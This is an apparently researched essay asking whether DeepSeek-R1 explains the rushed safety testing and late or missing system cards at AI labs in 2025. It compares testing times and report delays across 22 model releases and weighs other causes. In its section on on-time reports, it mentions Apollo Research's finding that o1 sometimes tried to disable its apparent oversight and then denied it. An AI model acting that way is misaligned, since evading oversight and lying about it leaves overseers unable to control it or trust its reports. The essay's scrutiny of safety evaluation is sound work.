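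OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied this, saying the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

A representative of the team that ran the tests gave a fuller defence on condition of anonymity. He confirmed that the tests had taken one week and said that this was enough, although the timing had been "squeezed". His team had spent the preceding weeks on dry runs and had arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the model arrived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had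 already tested.

The fallback is the best part of this defence, because it means OpenAI could have kept its launch date without releasing a model that had failed. That makes the party invitations less damning than they sound. But the fallback would have worked only if a week was long enough to notice a problem and the Safety Advisory Group had time to understand the results. The representative's team had warned the group beforehand that its time would be limited. He said of the arrangement, "This (was) just not the best way to do it," and Held promised that the company would allow more time in future.

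Some testers may have seen the model before the week of final tests. In a filing in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI writes that red-teamers had versions of a model, apparently GPT-4o, "for several months before deployment". Because OpenAI had held some features back in May, part of that period may have come after the main launch. Otherwise, as with o3 a year later, some people worked for months with versions that were still changing, while others had a few days with something close to the final model.

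OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card in August, about three months after the launch. Users waited roughly four times as long for it as they did in 2025 for the Deep Research card or the first card on Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR's write-up of its own GPT-4o evaluation, which Pulse Augur lists, follows a method that METR described that August, so METR's findings also came out well after the public had the model. The GPT-4o delay drew much less criticism than the two in 2025, and most of the coverage was about the testing.

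### How long METR had with o1-preview

OpenAI's next important release was o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* dates the release to 12 September 2024 and ranks the model second among the 71 that Epoch tracked from before that date. This time OpenAI published the system card on the day of release.

According to the card, METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, the smaller o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and it worked until 9 September. It therefore had six days with o1-preview itself, or two weeks counting from the early version. Those two weeks included about ten working days, excluding weekends and a public holiday.

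How the days are counted affects the comparison with 2025. OpenAI's figure of 15 days for METR's access to o3 included earlier checkpoints and was probably a count of working days. The same count for o1-preview gives about ten days, not six. METR's access still grew between September 2024 and April 2025, but by much less than an increase from six days to fifteen.

METR found that neither model did better than the best public one on its tests of autonomous work. But METR added in its summary that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". It could not rule out that the models had failed some tasks only because of a poor prompt or an unsuitable scaffold.

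The models METR tested seemed to plan and reason well but struggled to use tools. Small changes to the scaffold improved the results considerably. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and METR could have fixed some of them with more time. OpenAI released o1-preview three days after METR stopped work, without an outside estimate of the upper limit of the model's capabilities.

The same card contains some of the best evidence on whether late changes to a model matter. OpenAI ran its hacking challenges on a "near-final" version of o1-preview and then on the final one. The score rose from 26.7% to 43% on high-school challenges and from 2.5% to 7.3% on professional ones, while both versions scored zero at college level. OpenAI rated the model "Low" for cybersecurity either way. In April 2025, the company answered complaints about testing checkpoints by saying that they were nearly identical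 to the final models. That was not true of o1-preview, at least on hacking, and OpenAI found the difference only by repeating the tests on the final version.

### The o1 card and the model it described

OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, again with a system card on the same day. Readers quickly noticed that o1 did worse on several tests than o1-preview, the trial version it was replacing. For example, it solved 13% of the college-level hacking challenges, compared with 25% for o1-preview.

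An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier version of o1, which followed instructions less well, and that the released version was better "in every meaningful way". He said he wasn't sure why OpenAI had not communicated this better. When someone asked why the company didn't test the current version and revise the system card, he answered that progress was so rapid that OpenAI now had to write more of these cards. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that rapid progress did not excuse failing to update the card, or even to mention in it that the results were out of date. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and got no substantive reply in the two days before he published.

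On 19 December, two weeks after the release, OpenAI (2024) added a section to the card that identified the versions.

| Part of the o1 testing | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, jailbreaks, factual errors, bias | The 5 December release |
| Tests in other languages | The 5 December release |
| Dangerous capabilities | A near-final checkpoint |
| Red-teaming | A near-final checkpoint |
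| METR's evaluation | An earlier checkpoint |
| American and British government institutes | A pre-release version without all the final safeguards |

The new section shows that Mowshowitz's title was too sweeping, because OpenAI had run many of the ordinary safety tests on the o1 model it released. However, Mowshowitz had noticed a drop on StrongReject, the jailbreak test on which GPT-4.1 would later score badly, and had hoped that the released o1 did better. According to OpenAI, that score came from the released model.

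OpenAI had partly disclosed the problem. On page 15 of the original card, OpenAI (2024) described the model in its dangerous-capability tests as "near-final" and warned that exact scores might vary. But the card used the name "o1" for both versions, and even a careful reader like Mowshowitz drafted a whole review before he noticed the problem.

The correction wasn't fully accurate. OpenAI lists the chain-of-thought safety tests among those it ran on the 5 December version, but the main one, a search for signs of deception in about 100,000 responses, used responses from o1-preview. OpenAI had also replaced the released model on 17 December, two days before the correction, with an improved o1 that the card did not cover.

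OpenAI argued that the earlier dangerous-capability results still applied because the base model had stayed the same and the late training mostly improved how well o1 followed formats and instructions. But OpenAI had itself blamed the low hacking scores largely on poor instruction-following, so the late training improved the skill that had held those scores down. The released o1 would therefore probably have done better at hacking than the card's scores indicate. It is unlikely to have reached "High", the level that would have blocked the release, but the "Low" rating is less reliable.

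METR judged that about 70% of the failures it saw in o1 were probably spurious, caused by things like the model misusing its tools. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats the model had learned in training. With an adapted scaffold, o1 still did about as well as people who had two hours for each attempt.

OpenAI reran its automated dangerous-capability tests on the versions of o3 it was about to launch, which it had failed to do for o1 four months earlier. Testers complained in 2025 about tests being run on earlier checkpoints, but this practice had been at its worst before DeepSeek released R1.

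Some testers had much longer with o1 than the "days" that the Financial Times' sources described for o3. Red-teamers worked on successive versions of o1 from October until early December, about two months. The o1-preview system card describes a similar arrangement that began in early August, around six weeks before the release. Not every red-teamer took part for the whole period, but if all of o3's testers had only a few days, testing time had shrunk since the autumn.

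### Reports that came out on time

The cases that newspapers covered were not representative of these two years. OpenAI published system cards on launch day for GPT-4, o1-preview and o1. Anthropic published a model card with the Claude 3 models in March 2024, and Google published technical reports with Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 Pro. Some of these documents were candid about problems. In the o1 card, OpenAI reported Apollo Research's finding that o1 sometimes tried to switch off what was presented to it as its own oversight, and that in nearly every follow-up interview it denied having misbehaved.

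Outside testers sometimes published more than they would in 2025. The American and British government institutes issued a joint report on o1 in December 2024, the month of its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They had shared their first findings with OpenAI before the launch. When OpenAI released o3, it named both institutes as testers but included nothing about their findings.

The joint report shows how such a test works and how little a short one can establish. Staff first tried the model on a small set of practice tasks and read its attempts for signs that something other than ability was limiting it. They adjusted the prompts, ran the full tests, fixed more problems and ran everything again. With ten attempts at each task, o1 solved 45% of a public set of 40 hacking challenges, against 35% for the best older model. On the British institute's own challenges, it did slightly worse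 than an older model at the easier level (79% against 90%) and matched it at the next level (both 46%).

The institutes warned that their version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and that a better-optimised one might score higher. They had access for a "limited period", whose length they did not disclose, and wrote that longer evaluations could reach clearer conclusions. METR said much the same about its limited time with o1-preview and, in 2025, with o3.

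### Less scrutiny and fewer promises

The lapses of 2023 and 2024 are probably undercounted, and part of the apparent rise in 2025 must come from people looking harder. Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in India took place in 2022, but the company did not confirm it until after The New Yorker's investigation. The dispute about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review became public through sworn testimony more than two years after the release. In 2025, by comparison, the Financial Times described o3's testing before the model was out, Fortune asked Google about its missing report eight days after the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and The Midas Project noticed within days that xAI had missed its deadline.

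Scrutiny in the earlier years also fell mostly on OpenAI, because a boardroom crisis, several resignations and a lawsuit exposed much about its internal decisions. Nothing similar happened at Google, Meta or xAI, so the early record makes OpenAI look like the main offender when it may only be the best documented. Windows Central's coverage of the 2025 complaints about rushed testing also repeats the remarks about the launch party and the failed process, which date from 2024 and concern GPT-4o, so readers could easily mistake one lapse for two.

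Changes in the companies' promises also distort the comparison. When Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing and Google announced Bard in February 2023, no company had signed the White House commitments, which date from that July. OpenAI had no Preparedness Framework until December 2023, and the Seoul commitments came eight days after the launch of GPT-4o. Releasing a model without a safety report therefore broke no public promise in February 2023 but could break several two years later. xAI missed a self-imposed deadline in May 2025, but it had set no such deadline in the earlier period.

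Companies are also judged against their own past practice. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, so people expected one for GPT-4o and complained when none came for GPT-4.1. A company that had never published one wouldn't have raised that expectation. A count of broken promises will therefore rise over time even if the companies' behaviour stays the same. This doesn't excuse the later lapses, since the companies chose to make the promises and got some credit for them.

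A fairer comparison uses measures that mean the same thing in both periods, such as the number of days between a model's public release and its safety report, or how long a given tester worked on the model. GPT-4's report came out 35 days after the model appeared in Bing, and GPT-4o's came out about three months after release. The reports for o1-preview and o1 came out the same day as the models, but readers had to wait another two weeks to learn which model most of the dangerous-capability results in the o1 report described.

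## How far DeepSeek-R1 explains the lapses

Observers who blamed DeepSeek for the lapses of spring 2025 implied that without R1, companies would have tested these models for longer and published their safety reports sooner. Little public evidence supports this. Companies published late or not at all almost as often in the two years before R1 as in the six months after it, and OpenAI's rate did not change. Accounts also conflict on whether any insider blamed DeepSeek for the shorter tests. The best case for the claim is Meta, because R1 reportedly alarmed the company, which then disclosed almost nothing about what its tests of Llama 4 found.

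### What to expect if R1 was the cause

If R1 made a large difference, one would expect four things:

- Lapses become more common or more serious after 20 January 2025.
- They are worst at the companies that R1 threatened most.
- Insiders or internal documents name DeepSeek as a reason for cutting tests or delaying reports.
- Lapses become rarer again as the alarm about DeepSeek fades.

None of these would be decisive. Lapses could have risen after January for reasons unrelated to R1, and an executive who shortened a test out of fear of DeepSeek might never have said so. But an explanation that did badly on all four would be hard to defend.

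R1 could also have set a lower standard for safety reporting without making anyone hurry. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the safety reports of seven developers and found nothing about safety evaluations in R1's 22-page technical report. According to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*, DeepSeek's app still became the top free app in Apple's App Store within days. A rival might have concluded that customers didn't care about safety reports, though no company is on record as reasoning this way.

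### Twenty-two releases before and after R1

The table shows the number of days from the developer's own first public release, including previews, to its first safety report of any length. Most of the testing times come from the list miclchen compiled from system cards and METR's reports. "Unknown" means that neither the company nor a tester has published a figure.

| Release | Days until the safety report | Outside testing before release |
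|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0 (35 from its appearance in Bing) | Unknown |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Apparently never published | Unknown |
| Gemini 1.0 (December 2023) | 0 | Unknown |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | 0 | "A number of weeks", perhaps partly after release |
| Claude 3 (March 2024) | 0 | Unknown |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | About 90 | About 10 weeks for some red-teamers |
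| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 0 | Unknown |
| Grok 2 (August 2024) | Never published | Unknown |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 0 | 6 days for METR, about 6 weeks for some red-teamers |
| o1 (December 2024) | 0 | About 2 months for some red-teamers |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | More than 90 | Unknown |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (20 January 2025)** | | |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 0 | Unknown |
| Deep Research (February 2025) | 23 | Unknown |
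| Grok 3 (February 2025) | Never published | Unknown |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0 | Unknown |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0 | 7 days for METR |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 22 | None known |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | 4 at most | Unknown |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Never published | Unknown |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | 0 | 15 days for METR |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 0 | 7 days with Sonnet 4 |
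| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 42 | Unknown |

If Llama 4's card counts as punctual, companies published safety reports late or not at all for four of the eleven releases before R1 and five of the eleven after it. That difference means very little, because if the nine lapses were scattered at random over the 22 releases, at least five would fall in the later group half the time. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if at least seven of the nine had come after R1, which would happen at random about 4% of the time.

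Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the releases as independent. They came from only five companies, and xAI's record before August 2025 reflects a single practice of not publishing safety reports.

A few judgement calls could also change the result. Counting GPT-4 from its appearance in Bing makes it a lapse and brings the two groups level at five each. Excusing GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model also brings them level, at four each. But the list omits some releases, such as Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and adding punctual releases from the earlier years would make the period after R1 look worse by comparison. With four added, the share of lapses before R1 falls to 4 in 15, but chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large about 28% of the time.

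OpenAI provides the clearest comparison because it released five of the listed models or products in each period. It published safety reports late or never for two of the five before R1 (GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and two of the five after it (Deep Research and GPT-4.1). In April, TechCrunch (2025) reported that GPT-4.1 had no safety report and cited other examples of OpenAI's poor recent record. One was the o1 system card of December 2024, which included results from a different version of the model. OpenAI published that card six weeks before DeepSeek released R1.

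The delays were also shorter after R1. The two before it lasted about 90 days or more, and the later ones lasted 22, 23 and 42 days. But lapses became more frequent. The four earlier ones are spread over about thirteen months, while the five later ones fall within six months, which probably explains some of the impression of a sudden decline. Most of that increase comes from companies releasing more models in a shorter time. A given release in April 2025 was only slightly more likely to lack a report than one a year before.

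The table is less useful for testing time, because the figure is unknown for 14 of the 22 releases. miclchen warns that the disclosed cases may not be representative, and the known figures measure different things. Ten weeks of access for a red-teamer who occasionally tried a new version of GPT-4o is not comparable to seven days of full-time work by METR on GPT-4.5. Red-teaming of GPT-4o also continued until late June 2024, about six weeks after the launch. Outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro may also have continued after its release, a year before Gemini 2.5 Pro. The testers had a version for several weeks starting in February 2024, and Google released the model that same month, so some of their work probably came after the release.

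METR is the only outside tester with figures from both periods, and it had more time to test o3 than o1-preview. It also published its findings sooner. According to the dated list of evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR published its own report on GPT-4o 86 days after the launch and its report on o1 after 57 days. It published its reports on GPT-4.5 and o3 on the day OpenAI released each model.

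Most of the fall in testing time that the press described, from months to days, took place before R1 existed. OpenAI had already compressed its main tests of GPT-4o into one week in May 2024. That left little room for testing to shrink further, but R1 could still plausibly have prevented a recovery. OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o tests to allow more time, and without R1 it might have kept that promise and given testers a month or more with o3. Comparing testing times before and after R1 can't rule this out, because nobody can observe the longer tests that might have happened.

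### Who blamed DeepSeek

The most direct evidence would be a statement from a tester or executive that a company had cut its tests because of DeepSeek. The Financial Times' eight unnamed sources come closest, since they blamed competition for OpenAI's haste, but other publications named different competitors when they retold the story.

The Decoder reports that, according to the sources, OpenAI wanted to keep pace with companies like Meta, Google and xAI. City AM lists the same three. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025), a short summary from the day of the report, names no rivals.

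DeepSeek appears in three other retellings. On the day of the report, Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* mentioned "heightened competition from new Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek" as its own background remark, without crediting the sources. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* is more ambiguous. It credits the Financial Times with the point that OpenAI was trying to keep its lead, then adds a sentence about DeepSeek that could be either the newspaper's or its own. Only Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), an article that a game-security company reposted, clearly attributes the explanation to the sources. In its version, they said OpenAI wanted to keep its competitive edge as open-weight models from rivals like DeepSeek gained ground.

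The sources most likely talked about competition in general or about the three American companies, and other journalists added DeepSeek as context. The Decoder and City AM probably took the same three names from the original report. The version in which the sources mention DeepSeek is dated three days later, when other outlets had already linked DeepSeek to the story. But both lists of American rivals begin with "like", so they may not be complete, and a source could have mentioned DeepSeek too.

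A person testing o3 attributed the hurry to demand. The tester told the newspaper that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, and added, in a passage that Windows Central reproduces, that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Customer demand and competition are hard to separate, since a company that keeps its customers waiting may lose them to a rival. But the tester did not mention DeepSeek or any other company.

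Insiders mentioned DeepSeek when they talked about products. R1 probably brought some release dates forward. On 27 January, Sam Altman called it "an impressive model" and promised in the same post to "pull up some releases", according to The Hill. He did not mention safety tests. A company can launch earlier without testing less if it starts testing earlier or drops features, so the post doesn't show that R1 shortened any test. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework does not name any rival.

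### Zvi Mowshowitz's argument about panic

In April 2025, shortly after the Financial Times' report, Zvi Mowshowitz made the most developed case for DeepSeek's influence. He thought people had badly misjudged R1, and that their overreaction was part of the reason OpenAI was rushing. He did not argue that R1 had overtaken American models.

He thought DeepSeek had done very impressive work for the money it spent, but had always been many months behind the leaders. He also thought people had understated its costs relative to those of American companies by "multiple orders of magnitude". Almost nobody had noticed that Google already had a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which showed users its chain of thought before R1 did. The public therefore believed that a Chinese company had suddenly caught up with or passed the American ones.

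Mowshowitz compared the result to the "missile gap", John F. Kennedy's mistaken claim around 1960 that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. That claim led to demands for more American missiles. He argued that the panic over R1 similarly put sudden pressure on OpenAI to bring releases forward and prove that it and the country had "still got it". Testers then had only days for work that he thought nobody could do properly in that time.

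The argument's strength is that it doesn't depend on how good R1 was. A company that fears looking beaten may rush even if its engineers know it is ahead. Altman's post fits this well, since he promised both "much better models" and earlier releases.

Mowshowitz may have understated how close R1 was, though. In Epoch AI's ranking, it is two points behind o1, which OpenAI had released in full only six weeks before R1. His claim of "many months" is easier to defend if counted from the release of o1-preview in September, or if R1 is compared with o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released. If R1 was close to the best public model, some of the alarm was reasonable. That would make "panic" a less accurate word for the rush, but it wouldn't weaken the link between the rush and R1.

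The argument is weakest at its last step, from pressure on releases to shorter tests. Mowshowitz's evidence is mostly about what people believed, such as a claim he had seen that same day that DeepSeek was still in the lead. For the tests themselves, he contrasts the months OpenAI used to take with the days it took now, but he offers no case in which OpenAI shortened a test because of R1. OpenAI's week of tests for GPT-4o, eight months before R1, shows that it could rush without any panic about China. He also called the overreaction only "part of" the cause, which may well be right. That claim would be consistent with everything in the table, since a contributing cause need not produce a visible jump in so few cases.

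### The companies R1 threatened most

OpenAI had the most direct reason to worry about R1 as a product, because R1 did much the same job as o1 and DeepSeek gave it away. Yet OpenAI's reasoning models had the best safety reports, when they should have had the worst if this pressure had decided when reports came out. OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after R1 and published its system card the same day. It had previewed the model in December, so it had probably done much of the testing before R1 appeared. That explanation does not apply to o3, which came out in April and also had a card on launch day. The Future of Life Institute counted 16 pages on dangerous capabilities in the o3 card, twice as many as in the May version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

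Deep Research fits the claim better because OpenAI launched it 13 days after R1 without a system card, though OpenAI published the card when it had promised to.

If alarm measures the threat, as Mowshowitz's argument suggests, Meta is the better test. It was the best-known American developer of open-weight models, and R1 was better than any open-weight model Meta had released. *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) relays a report from The Information that Meta had set up four teams to study DeepSeek. Two were to work out how DeepSeek had made its models so cheap to train and run, one was to find out what data it had used, and one was to consider how to restructure Llama to be more like DeepSeek's models. Mathew Oldham, who directed Meta's AI infrastructure, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might outperform the next version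 of Llama.

According to The Decoder, the story first came out when an employee described panic in Meta's AI division on Blind, an app where staff post anonymously. A Meta spokesperson played it down, saying the company had regularly evaluated all competing models since it formed its generative AI group. Studying a rival's model is normal, but having four teams do it at once suggests more than routine interest.

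Meta released the first Llama 4 models on 5 April, about ten weeks after that report. Fortune (2025) was already discussing Meta's safety report for the models on 9 April, so it was not late, but it contained too little.

The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's model card for Llama 4 ran to about 14 and a half pages, with two on ordinary safety tests and one on dangerous capabilities. The institute described the information on weapons and cyberattacks as "minimal details" with no quantitative results. In *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, a copy of the card on NVIDIA's website, Meta wrote that it had used tests designed by experts to assess whether Llama 4 could help people plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks. It did not say what the tests consisted of, how the model scored or what Meta concluded. The section on child safety omits the same information.

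On cyberattacks, Meta described how it identified the abilities an attacker would need and built challenges to test for them. The version of the card quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives the results in one sentence, stating that the models did not create a risk that could plausibly lead to catastrophe. The copy on NVIDIA's site does not include that sentence. By contrast, Meta reported that training took 7.38 million hours of chip time and caused an estimated 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions, and it gave the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks to one decimal place.

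Stanford's researchers scored the card in the same way, giving Meta a point for publishing capability results at release and another for listing the risks it had considered, but none for the results of its risk tests. Meta also missed the points for disclosing which outsiders had tested the model before release and whom it had hired to assess risks. It could have earned the point on outside testing just by stating that there had been none.

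The missing results matter more for Llama 4 than they would for a closed model. In its general safety tests, Meta used Llama with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that filters questions and answers. Anyone who downloads Llama 4 can run it without the filter or fine-tune it to stop refusing. Meta cannot recall the model or add safeguards to copies already downloaded, so the public needs to know what the model can do without the filter.

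Meta's safety reporting got thinner after R1, which had reportedly shaken Meta more than any other company. With Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta released a long research paper that included controlled trials of whether the model helped volunteers with cyberattacks or with planning chemical and biological attacks. The paper reported no significant benefit. Meta could argue that Llama 4 needed less testing because it was not at the frontier, and the benchmark section of its model card compares it only with earlier Llama models, but Meta had published more about Llama 3.1, which was itself an earlier model.

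The reports about Meta's four teams are the closest evidence on record that DeepSeek-R1 explains the lapses, but they are still circumstantial. The teams worked on cost, data and model design, and nothing in the reports concerns safety tests or the documents Meta would publish. The teams' work could have left less time to test the final version of Llama 4 if Meta changed the model late to copy DeepSeek's methods. No one has shown that this happened, and Meta has not disclosed how long it tested the model.

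Hurry is also a poor explanation for results that never appear. A company in a rush might publish a short card at launch and add the numbers a few weeks later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in July 2025, three months after Meta's release, the Future of Life Institute still found no figures on dangerous capabilities in Meta's card. By then Meta had either chosen not to publish the results or had none worth publishing. Time pressure at launch also can't fully explain the missing reports for GPT-4.1, released in April, and Grok 3, released in February.

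### After the alarm

The alarm over DeepSeek peaked in the last days of January 2025, so if it caused the lapses, they should have become rarer over the following year. Reporting did improve, though slowly. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card, as Fortune (2025) noted, but published one that August, and Google later gave Gemini 3 Pro a separate safety report. Meta changed the most. *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company published a 158-page safety report on its new model Muse Spark in April 2026, about a week after releasing the model. The report was more than ten times as long as the Llama 4 card, although it came out later relative to the launch.

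The improvement is hard to credit to calmer feelings about DeepSeek, because laws that require safety reports took effect in the same period. Testing time is a better guide, and it did not recover in the same way. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in August 2025 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, that November. Most of the other periods in miclchen's list are much shorter:

- The UK's AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025.
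- The institute tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days that November.
- It had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.
- SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days with two versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

Apollo Research also received Claude Opus 4.6, less than two weeks before its launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. In July 2026, a year and a half after R1, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that the pace of development and the cost of computing power were putting pressure on testers.

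Testers are still short of time, even though people have stopped worrying about DeepSeek. R1 could still be the cause if it started a race in which companies that sped up in early 2025 kept going because their American rivals had sped up too. This is plausible, but ordinary competition among OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which were already racing to release models before January 2025, would also explain the shortage.

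## Other explanations for the lapses

Commentators and the companies have offered at least five other explanations: rivalry among American companies, a change of government in Washington, more frequent releases, cheaper automated tests, and the loss of safety staff at OpenAI. Rivalry has the best evidence, including a case from 2024 in which OpenAI reportedly timed a launch to upstage Google and squeezed its main safety tests into a week. None of the five explains every case or rules out some influence from DeepSeek. The missing reports are harder to explain than the short tests, because a company that has already run its tests needs little extra time to publish the results.

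### Rivalry among American companies

A company that launches after its rivals may lose customers and attention to them, so its leaders have a reason to set the launch date first and fit the safety tests into whatever time is left.

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), the company timed its demonstration of GPT-4o to "steal the thunder" from Google, which planned to present new Gemini features later that week. OpenAI's staff had one week to test the model for dangerous capabilities. Fortune's sources also said that "relentless pressure" to launch GPT-4o and o1 strained the research and safety teams. They described friction between the commercial teams and the people who checked for risks such as biological weapons.

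This is stronger evidence than any linking DeepSeek to a particular test. It involves a named rival, a launch date and a shortened test, all eight months before R1. The link between the rivalry and the shortened test is still partly an inference, because the timing and the testing come from separate press reports, and OpenAI denied cutting corners.

Rivalry also fits the o3 case, since City AM named Google, Meta and xAI as the companies OpenAI was racing. But the rivalry dated from early 2023, so it can explain an increase in lapses only if it had intensified, which it probably had. In February 2025 xAI released a model that it said beat OpenAI's, and a month later Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led on several benchmarks.

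Rivalry explains late reports better than missing ones. Once GPT-4.1 was out, OpenAI could have published a system card without delaying anything. Rivalry also doesn't explain why Anthropic, which had the same competitors, published its safety report on launch day.

### The political turn of early 2025

President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. The order had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, but not with the public. Three weeks later, at the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety. Nolan and Kahn also note that the US and the UK refused to sign the summit's agreement on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI.

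The companies had made their White House promises to a previous administration that wanted them. No law penalized companies for missing safety reports, so the main consequence of a lapse was disapproval, and the new administration seemed unlikely to disapprove. That might make a company slower to publish reports, but it gives no obvious reason to shorten testing.

The repeal of Biden's executive order on AI and the release of DeepSeek's R1 both happened on 20 January 2025, so comparing releases before and after that date tests both explanations together. The difference between the two periods is small, which is equally strong evidence against each. Companies could have anticipated the repeal after Trump's election in November 2024, and that might explain why Google made Gemini 2.0 Flash available that December without a model card. It can't explain the three-month wait for GPT-4o's system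 card, which happened under Biden and ended before the election.

The companies also did not behave as if their promises had lapsed. On 7 February OpenAI (2025) published an update on its voluntary commitments, five days after it had launched Deep Research without a system card. Google insisted that it was keeping its commitments. Neither company is known to have answered its critics by pointing out that the administration that had asked for the promises was gone. The American government's testing institute was still testing models that spring, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.

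Nolan and Kahn suggested that politics and growing rivalry together might be leading companies to retreat from their promises. The two experts they quoted emphasized rivalry. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said the pressure to be first and dominant "is more prevalent than it used to be" and that safety standards were falling across the industry. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that companies that could not keep even basic transparency promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly in their competitive rush to dominate the field". Kahn and Nolan reported that, a week later, he described Google's thin model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a sign of "a race to the bottom".

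The word "clearly" is too strong, because a company can test a model fully without publishing a report, and Google said it had tested its model. Wachter's view fits the faster pace of releases, but she gave no example of a company that had cut a test to keep up. Neither expert mentioned DeepSeek in the quoted remarks.

### More frequent releases

OpenAI released GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 over almost 21 months. It then released o3-mini, Deep Research, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3 in less than 11 weeks. If a full safety report takes about as much work as before, a company releasing models this fast has to hire more people, publish reports late, or decide that some models don't need one. An OpenAI employee had already cited the growing number of safety reports to explain the outdated results in o1's report.

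OpenAI had pointed out that improving a model no longer always required a major new training run. A company might reasonably think that a model built on an older one needs only a short supplement to the older model's report.

Google adopted a version of this approach when it said it would publish its fuller report "once per model family". Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, noted that Google differed from its rivals in publishing technical reports only for models past the experimental stage. A family report makes sense if it comes out with the first model and covers the later ones in advance, but Google published its technical report 12 weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first model in its family.

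Google may never have to publish a report for some models. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only". Under the rule that Tulsee Doshi described, Google publishes the card with the finished product, so it would never have had to publish one for this model. But Doshi presented the practice as unsettled, and Techsoma quotes her as saying that Google was "still trying to determine the right way to put these models out".

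The pace of releases is a fairly good explanation for the lapses with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, and perhaps with Deep Research, which OpenAI had adapted from an early o3. It doesn't explain the lapses with Grok 3, which came six months after Grok 2, or with Llama 4, for which Meta promptly published a model card but left out the results.

OpenAI's more frequent releases somewhat weaken the contrast with Anthropic, which had only two major launches between February and May 2025 and so had fewer reports to write. But companies decide how often to release models. OpenAI could have held GPT-4.1 back for two days and covered it in the o3 system card. And if a company releases models more often because its rivals do, its pace is also partly a result of rivalry.

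### Cheaper automated tests

Johannes Heidecke defended OpenAI by saying that automation had made its testing more efficient, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that it was not "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced. If software can do in a day what took experts weeks, testing can take less time without getting worse.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI adds that, in the areas it tracked, its models' own limitations had until then made it confident they were safe to release. A quick check may well be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. That reasoning is weaker for o3, which OpenAI thought was close to such a threshold in biology.

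An efficient company and a careless one can both finish testing in a few days. Several kinds of evidence would help tell them apart.

| Evidence | If OpenAI became more efficient | If OpenAI cut corners | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of test | The same or more | Fewer, with slow and costly ones dropped first | No published results for newer models fine-tuned on dangerous biology |
| Tests on the final version | Repeated, because they are cheap | Skipped | Repeated for o3's automated tests, but not for o1's |
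| Time for outside testers | Much the same, since automation saves them less | Shorter | More for METR with o3 than with o1-preview; unknown for most others |
| Doubts raised by expert testers | A delay while staff investigate | A launch on schedule | OpenAI released the April GPT-4o update despite some doubts |
| Staff hours and computing power | Fewer hours for the same coverage | Less coverage too | No published figures |

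OpenAI's automated testing of o3 looks like a gain in efficiency, while the missing fine-tuning results and the GPT-4o update look more like the result of cutting corners. Georgetown Law concluded that OpenAI had released the update prematurely. Automation makes it easier to repeat existing tests, but OpenAI had not written a test for sycophancy.

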